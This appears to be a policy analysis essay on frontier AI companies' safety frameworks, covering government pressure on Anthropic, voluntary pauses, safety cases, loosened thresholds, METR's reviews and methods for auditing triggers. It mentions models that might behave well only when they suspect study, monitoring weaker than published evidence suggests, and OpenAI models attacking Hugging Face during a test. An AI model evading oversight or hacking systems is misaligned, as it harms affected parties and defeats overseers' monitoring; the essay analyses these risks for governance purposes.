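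Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from much military business. They also threatened, as an alternative, to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei objected that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic kept the restrictions. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department.

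Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

The dispute had little to do with Anthropic's safety framework. The two restrictions came from the company's usage terms, and none of the framework's four capability thresholds concerns surveillance or ordinary autonomous weapons. The dispute is still the best available evidence of what could happen if a government objected to a safeguard that the framework calls for, such as the biological classifiers. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can resist, at least for a time, if it accepts the harm to itself. But a government can quickly turn to another supplier, as OpenAI's agreement shows.

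The frameworks give some guidance if a state merely demands access. Anthropic could exempt a government agency from its classifiers as a trusted user once the officer responsible for Anthropic's policy had reviewed the contract. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic wants developers to argue convincingly that their models will not make a catastrophe much more likely, no matter who has them, even a team backed by a powerful state. Read literally, this covers the developer's own government, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, reasoning that recipients will not misuse the model. Neither company explains how it would apply that reasoning to an army.

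If a government forbade a safeguard, Anthropic would have to report the change in its next risk report. But its policy lets it redact material to comply with national security restrictions, and the same legal limits apply to the version that outside reviewers see. Anthropic would have to disclose that it had redacted something, but readers might not learn that a safeguard had been removed. OpenAI's rule against deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards has no exception for government orders and no instructions for responding to one.

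Neither policy provides for a government taking control of the company or its models. Anthropic recommends internal controls strong enough to restrain even its own chief executive once AI can automate research. Those controls might slow an official who took over, but someone with lawful authority over the company could order staff to change them.

A company cannot reasonably be expected to promise to defy the law, but it could decide in advance who must receive a government order that conflicts with its safety framework, when it would go to court, and which safeguards it would keep even if that meant withdrawing a model.

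### New owners, shareholders and courts

SpaceX absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. xAI had published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, when it was a separate company. A merger leaves a voluntary policy in place but changes who can cancel it. The people who wrote the policy may leave, and the new owner may have other businesses and government contracts to protect.

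California's SB 53 offers some protection by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A new owner could therefore weaken the framework but would have to do so publicly.

Anthropic's own rules give similar protection. Its chief executive and responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whose consent it does not need. The new text can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it. The policy has no clause on a change of owner. At OpenAI, new leaders could weaken the framework without changing its text, since they decide whether to accept the advisory group's recommendations.

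Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, which gave it new owners to satisfy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had warned in September that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that Amodei was apparently not worried enough to delay the share offering, and argued that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest cannot align. That is too absolute, because companies also lose customers when safety fails. But the two will sometimes conflict, and shareholders who bought in for growth will then press for release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This gives them a defence if they delay a model, but does not oblige them to delay it.

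Competition law can also discourage companies from holding back together. On 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit may fail, because antitrust law generally forbids agreements between competitors but not similar decisions that each makes alone. Even so, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a joint delay.

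*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have a developer pause certain work when its model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work, and everyone would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. One version is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure. Competitors who stop work in response to a shared signal would be doing something close to what the subscribers allege.

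Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results. An agreement on when to stop training is riskier for the companies, and they would probably want a law or a government order to support it.

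### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Companies do still hold back alone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, described several restraints that Anthropic had adopted without waiting for its rivals. News reports tended to run them together, but they apply to different stages of a model's life:

| What Anthropic held back | Terms | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
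| General release of new frontier models | Paused until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Delayed, with limited use in the meantime | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights, and better alignment |
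| Use of new frontier models to improve later ones | A 14-day wait, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on AI improving itself |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining the release pause and admitting that it pushed back some launches. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led to the pretraining delay. Amodei could extend that delay if progress by January is disappointing.

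Anthropic's policy did not clearly require any of this. The release pause is encouraging because the company acted on a weakness in its own safeguards before relying on them for stronger models.

It is less certain how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues meanwhile. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait as AI took over research, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and they leave out the value of better security, which was a main purpose of the delay.

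One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, but the staff moves are harder to explain that way. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

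The company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, after dipping below the $83 offering price the week before, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, and investors too may have thought the company's restraint would cost it little.

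There are earlier examples of companies holding back on their own. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. OpenAI also paused training that summer without a matching promise from its rivals, though a security incident contributed to the pause.

### Does restraint spread?

Amodei defends acting alone by arguing that good practice spreads, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, and that rivals copy that too. Recruitment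 probably spreads a published safety method better than it spreads a delay, which costs a rival revenue every week.

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. It says a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be difficult because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

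A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, puts illustrative numbers on the dilemma. Suppose the development of very powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic stays in the race, but only 60 per cent if it stops and others continue. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But it might also persuade the others to stop. If a joint stop had a 95 per cent chance of going well, and q is the chance of bringing one about, stopping alone would be better when:

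0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

This holds when q is above about 57 per cent. People who agree about the dangers can still disagree about q, and much of the argument between Anthropic and its critics is about its value. A six-week delay needs far less persuasion to be worthwhile than a permanent stop, because the company gives up less if nobody follows.

Many people in the industry would rather have a government decide. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government in July to support an international effort to pace AI. Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. OpenAI also wants to combine joint action by companies with government measures that change the companies' incentives.

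In the November essay, Amodei went further and proposed that the government be able to block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Such an order would bind rivals in the same country without an agreement between them. Lifland supports this power despite its problems, but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The February dispute is a good reason to insist on one, because officials who can block a dangerous release may be tempted to use that power against a company whose safeguards they dislike.

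## Do risk reports and safety cases solve the problem of fixed triggers?

A company that discovers that a premise of its framework has failed can rewrite the framework or act without waiting for a trigger. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026 although its policy did not clearly require it to. One could therefore object that voided triggers matter less than they seem, because alert people with good information can catch dangers that no framework lists.

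Both companies now rely less on fixed thresholds and more on written arguments. Whether that solves the problem depends largely on who decides whether an argument is good enough.

### From thresholds to arguments

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of ability with a set of safeguards, and specified in advance the tests that would show when a model had reached the next one. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced those tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still below the threshold. On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0, it also gave up fixed safeguard levels for future models. It replaced them with the "strong argument" for safety that it recommends to all developers, along with its own risk reports and roadmap. GovAI points out that Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had in place.

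An argument of this kind resembles a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

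For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and direct tests of their alignment. The seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that Anthropic has thought of the ways things could go badly wrong.

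Any list of thresholds depends on the same assumption, but readers have to work it out for themselves. Safety cases are a real improvement because they state the assumption as a numbered claim that a reviewer can challenge.

The four supports for the third claim are less reassuring than their number suggests. Anthropic describes two of them as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two as making it only "somewhat unlikely". They add up to "very unlikely" only if they can fail separately. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a badly misaligned model. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

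0.3^4 = 0.0081, or about 0.8 per cent

Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that defeats all four at once, such as a model that behaves well whenever it suspects that somebody is studying it. The chance of missing the problem becomes:

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0081) = 0.107, or about 11 per cent

The numbers are invented, but they show how one shared premise can undo a safety case in much the same way as a trigger.

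A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is the same type of evidence, which is useful but becomes weaker each time a new model differs from the old ones.

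OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning runs include some protection against this. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, a second person must look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a "dissent report", which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The guidelines also require a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case.

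TEPCO and Boeing had no equivalent of that last provision. But everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI. The company also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the added complexity of each new level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

### The argument over Anthropic's rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, helped develop the original idea of such policies with METR in 2023. He now thinks binding commitments that will still make sense years later are harder to write than he had believed.

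Karnofsky argues that if declaring a threshold crossed means enormous expense or a pause, the company has a reason to conclude that no model has crossed it. He also doubts that there is a single line to cross. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it was unsure about biological risk. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company could remain this uncertain for a long time, and Karnofsky expects that if it paused alone during that period, most people would think it was raising a false alarm.

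A fixed standard can also lead a company to prioritize the wrong work. Under the old policy, Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller security improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

Yet he credits the same policy with Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse. Building them required help from teams across the company that had other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same level of protection without something very like the old rule. His account is good evidence that a firm requirement can get work done that good intentions would not, especially since he argued for loosening the requirements.

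GovAI's two reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its pledge to pause and either fallen behind its rivals or used an escape clause that let it relax the pledge if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Relying on the clause would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic drop the pledge and explain why, as it did. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

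Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and of offering little in return, since nothing in the new policy automatically blocks a release. Companies are supposed to make a "strong argument", but he objects that "They decide what is a good argument." He accepts that letting a government decide would also be dangerous, because officials could use a veto over releases as leverage.

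In October, Amodei answered similar criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly safety measures Anthropic had taken, such as its strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos.

Anthropic described its old policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but the policy always contained an escape clause in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. People who believed the description have a fair complaint, even if the new policy is a more honest account of what the company will do.

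### Do thresholds move when models reach them?

Anthropic's record offers four tests of Mowshowitz's expectation that companies will move a threshold once a model gets close to it:

| Date | Old rule | New rule | How close the models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate and adapt autonomously required stronger safeguards | Autonomy became a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests and faster preparation | Anthropic had not declared any model past it |
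| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covered theft by employees | It excluded sophisticated insiders | Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher crossed a threshold | Only a doubling in the pace of AI progress did | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found the old threshold hard to rule out |
| May 2026 | AI that could "significantly help" create novel weapons crossed a threshold | It had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | In August, Anthropic said its models might give significant help |

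All four changes in the table loosened an existing rule, and at least three came when a model was near it. Anthropic has also added new thresholds, such as the one for sabotage, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss. The timing could be innocent, because people may not notice the flaws in a definition until they have to apply it to a real model. But if Anthropic were only correcting flaws, some of the changes should have made a rule stricter.

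The first change probably did little harm, because the original autonomy threshold would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic adopted in 2025 anyway over concerns about biological weapons. By early 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had stopped testing for autonomy and assumed that all its models had it. That cautious assumption is sensible, but Anthropic had already removed the automatic requirement for safeguards, so autonomy never triggered them.

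Companies do sometimes let a trigger fire, which counts against Mowshowitz. In November 2026 Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met when it could have revised the definition again, and OpenAI applied its Critical label to Astra to its own considerable disadvantage. The fairest reading is that companies are most likely to move a threshold when keeping it would hurt them, which is also when outsiders most need it to stay fixed.

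### What outside reviewers found

If a company judges its own arguments, the obvious remedy is to have somebody else check them. METR has done most of this checking. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), written as practice for later obligations, argued that the risk of misaligned Anthropic models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

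On 20 October 2026, three METR researchers gave a more critical assessment of the eight-claim argument described above in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

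If a safety case concludes that risk is low mainly because the models lack certain abilities, that conclusion will no longer hold once a model gains them. The safety case then works like a capability threshold without a number. Anthropic would need to notice when its models had become capable enough to invalidate the argument, which is the same problem it had with its old tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the report, also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the published version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had good reasons for some of its redactions, but someone who read only the published version would have had too much confidence in the company.

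The researchers called their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments. A contract that allows a veto makes a favourable verdict harder to trust, even though it does not prove that the reviewer held back.

Outside criticism affects what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed. But METR's review came out on 8 May, three months after Anthropic assessed the model in question, and the October review came three months after the date it covered. Reviews this late can improve the next argument, but they can't prevent the deployment of a model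 that is already in use.

### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic has since given reviewers better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. It cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, though it can require narrow redactions.

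OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded reviewers can look for problems that a company's report leaves out. A reviewer who reads only the report is limited to the dangers its writers thought of, but one with access to internal systems might have found the contractor accounts that bypassed the classifiers. Readers can also judge redactions more easily when the reviewer can describe them. METR's November assessment of research at Anthropic included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

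Amodei compared the idea to bank supervision, in which examiners work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

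People also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. A former employee knows where to look for problems, but may share former colleagues' assumptions about what is safe.

METR's two autumn reviews, published after Gyges wrote, weaken the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't make Anthropic delay a model. Even bank examiners, who had much more power, did not get Silicon Valley Bank to fix its problems in time. Benton wants companies to write frameworks that meet minimum standards of adequacy and to let independent assessors verify compliance. If somebody else set the standard, an assessor could say that an argument fails to meet it, not just that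 the argument is unconvincing.

### Europe's duty to revise

The European Union has come closest to writing such a standard. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act. The chapter on safety and security requires signatories to keep a framework and review it at least every 12 months.

A company must review its framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy, or will do so. The code's examples include a major change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss involving its own or a similar model, and safeguards that have become much less effective. The review must cover both whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. If the company then changes the framework, it must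 record how and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version.

A second duty applies to individual models. When a company explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, it must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The company must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model changes materially, for instance by gaining new tools or more inference compute, or if new developments cast doubt on the tests. These provisions cover several of the scenarios in earlier sections and, unlike most company policies, deal directly with failed premises.

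The code's duty to review depends on what a company has reasonable grounds to believe, and the company is the first to judge whether it has those grounds. If the code had applied to nuclear plants, TEPCO's tsunami estimate would arguably have been reasonable grounds for a review, but TEPCO could still have called the estimate provisional.

The code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, though the company must still comply with the AI Act by other means. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will interpret these duties.

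Companies have also written separate documents to satisfy the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. Calvin describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as weaker than the company's main policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei's defence is again that the company needs flexibility. A regulator could therefore find a compliance document adequate even though the main safety policy rests on a premise that has failed.

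### Changing a rule while a model is close to it

A change in the world can void a fixed trigger without the people who wrote it knowing. People using their judgement can respond to the change, but their judgement fails if they persuade themselves, even without being dishonest, that the evidence is better than it is. Karnofsky's point about incentives applies here too, because a company that finds its own argument unconvincing may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars.

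OpenAI has started to move partway back toward fixed triggers. In November it proposed a series of limits, and developers would have to show at each limit that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. Shared limits would be harder for one company to change. But OpenAI wants the limits to change as confidence in safety grows, so somebody would still have to decide when that confidence was justified.

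A company could also let staff use their judgement to tighten a rule at once, but apply a looser rule only to models whose training began after the company published it. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to Congress's pay until after the next election. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have redefined its biological threshold in May 2026, but it would have had to judge its existing models by the old wording. A badly drafted threshold would stay in force for one more generation of models, but that is a fairly short time when developers release a new model every few months.

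## How can someone find the missing scenarios before they happen?

A rule about when a company may loosen a threshold doesn't help anyone notice that the threshold was wrong from the start. Military planners, bank supervisors and chemical engineers have developed methods for noticing such mistakes earlier, by asking what a plan assumes and what would happen if those assumptions were false.

### Assumptions that planners forget they made

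Around the end of the Cold War, the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by projecting current trends into a likely future. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, started from the Army's existing plans instead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
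2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within a fixed planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to keep an assumption true.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure anyway.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* uses a dinner date to illustrate the last two steps. Taking an unreliable car to the garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

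The RAND team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 stated and eight implicit. Among the examples it published, the team judged only the implicit ones important, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would work. This makes sense because planners tend to write down the assumptions they have already thought about. Dewar adds that success can hide an assumption, because people forget what a plan depended on once it works and becomes routine.

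To find out what might break the assumptions, the team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, without requiring them to predict anything. An AI safety researcher who had slept for two years might ask whether people still read the code that trains new models, or whether anyone can download a model as good as today's best.

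Good signposts were harder to find. The team looked for an event that would clearly show the Army turning from foreign conflicts to problems at home, but couldn't find one. The oil company Shell did better in the 1980s, when it was considering an expensive gas platform. The project depended on gas prices, which might collapse if Western Europe bought more Soviet gas. Shell's planners identified politicians and economists who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, a public event that would have been hard to fake.

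The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar and colleagues accepted that they could not prove its value without a competing plan for comparison, and judged it by whether planners found it useful. In late 2000, a manufacturer's head of planning was surprised to learn through the method that the company's plans assumed continued economic growth. The company agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before it had finished doing so, and the discovery came too late to help much.

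### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure, whereas in an ordinary stress test it starts with a bad scenario and calculates its losses.

The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), international guidance since replaced by later standards, recommended reverse tests. Before the financial crisis, banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses no larger than three months' earnings, and senior managers often dismissed harsher ones as implausible. A reverse test makes harsh scenarios harder to dismiss because managers must assume the bank has failed and explain how it happened.

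New Zealand's central bank ran a reverse stress test in 2024. *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (Adams-Kane, 2024) describes how each bank received a target level of capital and looked for a plausible scenario that would reduce its capital to that level. The bank then modelled the scenario and adjusted its severity until the result roughly matched the target. Several banks concluded that a combination of events was the most likely cause of failure.

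Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) required firms to use the method. Under its *Reverse stress testing* rules, a firm had to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable, assess their likelihood, and act if the risk was unacceptably high. Its senior managers or governing body had to approve the results at least once a year. The PRA defined failure as the point when the market loses confidence in a firm, which can happen well before the firm runs out of money. Confidence can disappear quickly, as it did among Silicon Valley Bank's depositors.

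Some banks say these tests revealed weaknesses they had missed, but self-reported success is weak evidence. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, checked more closely by asking 110 banks to find geopolitical events that would take three percentage points off their main capital ratio. Most produced sensible scenarios suited to their own business, but some were too optimistic about how they would respond, assuming, for example, that they could sell loans at good prices during a crisis. An AI company that plans to pause in an emergency should likewise ask whether it could still do so in the week a rival releases a better model.

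The pre-mortem applies the same idea with much less effort. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes how a leader tells the team, before a project starts, to imagine that it has failed badly. Everyone separately writes down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out until all have been recorded. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. The exercise can bring out reasons that people rarely volunteer in an ordinary planning meeting. At one large company, an executive suggested that the imagined failure of an environmental project happened because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

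A 1989 experiment on imagining that an outcome has already happened measured the number and kind of explanations people gave, but not whether they were correct. Klein overstates the result by citing it as showing that people become 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome. In *The premortem*, Collins describes the academic literature as thin. In one study, 178 students assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and a pre-mortem reduced their confidence in it more than other forms of criticism did. This is useful if planners are overconfident, but it doesn't show that the students found the right flaws. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the method, came closer to practice with a study in which 52 army cadets planned and carried out six short field exercises. However, flaws in a safety framework may stay hidden for years rather than showing up within hours, as they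 do in a field exercise.

### Noticing that the system has changed

These methods help people find weak assumptions, but somebody has to decide when to look again. In June 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Two months earlier, workers had removed a cracked reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe. Nobody properly calculated whether the pipe could withstand the forces on it, and the only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor.

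Chemical companies now use a procedure called management of change to catch such mistakes. Under a US rule from 1992, a company that handles large amounts of dangerous chemicals must review any change to its equipment, materials or procedures before making it. The review covers the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The company must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts. Only a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one, is exempt. In addition to these reviews, the company must recheck its whole hazard analysis at least every five years.

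The evidence for this method comes largely from accidents. In 1998, six workers died at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, when they opened a drum that had not cooled properly after a power cut. The plant was operating in an unusual way, though it had no new equipment. US investigators concluded that companies should apply management of change to abnormal conditions too. Cases like this show what can happen without a review, but not how many accidents reviews prevent.

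For an AI company, a change might be giving a model internet access, letting it work for days instead of hours, or making it available to a new group of users. Fixing a spelling mistake in the interface would be a replacement in kind. Turning off the biological classifiers on the contractors' platforms would have required a review even though the model stayed the same.

### A procedure for one trigger

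A company, or a critic with a copy of its framework, can combine the four methods into one procedure:

1. State the trigger in a sentence, including who acts, on what evidence and by when. If the framework doesn't supply one of these, that is already a finding.
2. List what must be true for the trigger to fire in time. If an item could be false and the trigger would still work, remove it.
3. Ask what could make each remaining item false within two years. Begin by imagining that serious harm has happened while everyone followed the rules, and have people write down explanations before they discuss them.
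4. Choose a signpost for each item, preferably something that people can count and that is hard to fake.
5. Name one person who will watch the signpost and has the authority to start a response.
6. Fix the response in advance, including a deadline.

The time limit matters because almost any assumption can fail eventually. Two years covers several generations of models but is short enough for people to think about specific developments. The company should repeat the procedure after any major change in how it builds or uses models, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

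### Auditing Anthropic's 30-day promise

Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. The promise depends on at least six assumptions.

**Somebody makes the determination.** The clause doesn't assign this job to anyone or set a deadline for it. It probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, because the officer oversees the policy and makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. Suppose staff start using a model widely on 1 March and the officer reaches a decision on 15 May. The 30 days would start on 15 May, so Anthropic could publish on 14 June, 105 days after wide use began, and still keep its promise. The 30 days wouldn't start at all if the officer never reached a decision.

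As a partial remedy, the policy requires the next regular risk report to explain how the company decided to deploy any covered internal model that came into use between reports, and whether the decision still looks reasonable. But that review happens after the model is already in use. A better warning sign would be the number of days since most employees gained access, which is the starting date METR used in its study of Anthropic's research. If the officer had not signed a decision after 14 days, the company could restrict the model to a small group until the officer signed one.

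**Anthropic's clause on internal use covers only misalignment and automated research.** When the company releases a significantly more capable model to the public, the analysis it owes also depends on chemical and biological risk. The internal clause leaves that risk out, presumably because Anthropic trusts its employees, but that reasoning fails if contractors can use the model or somebody steals the weights. Neither clause covers hacking ability. If a model broke into another company's systems by itself, Anthropic would probably treat this as misalignment, but the internal clause may not cover a model that did so on an employee's instructions.

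One signpost would be anyone other than an employee getting access to an internal model. Another would be a test showing that an internal model is much better at biology or hacking than any model Anthropic has analysed publicly. Either could require the company to add the related risk to its analysis.

**The model counts as "internally deployed".** Anthropic's policy doesn't define this term. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a company could argue that a test is not deployment. Anthropic could fix this by treating a model as deployed once it can use tools and access a network, whatever it is being used for.

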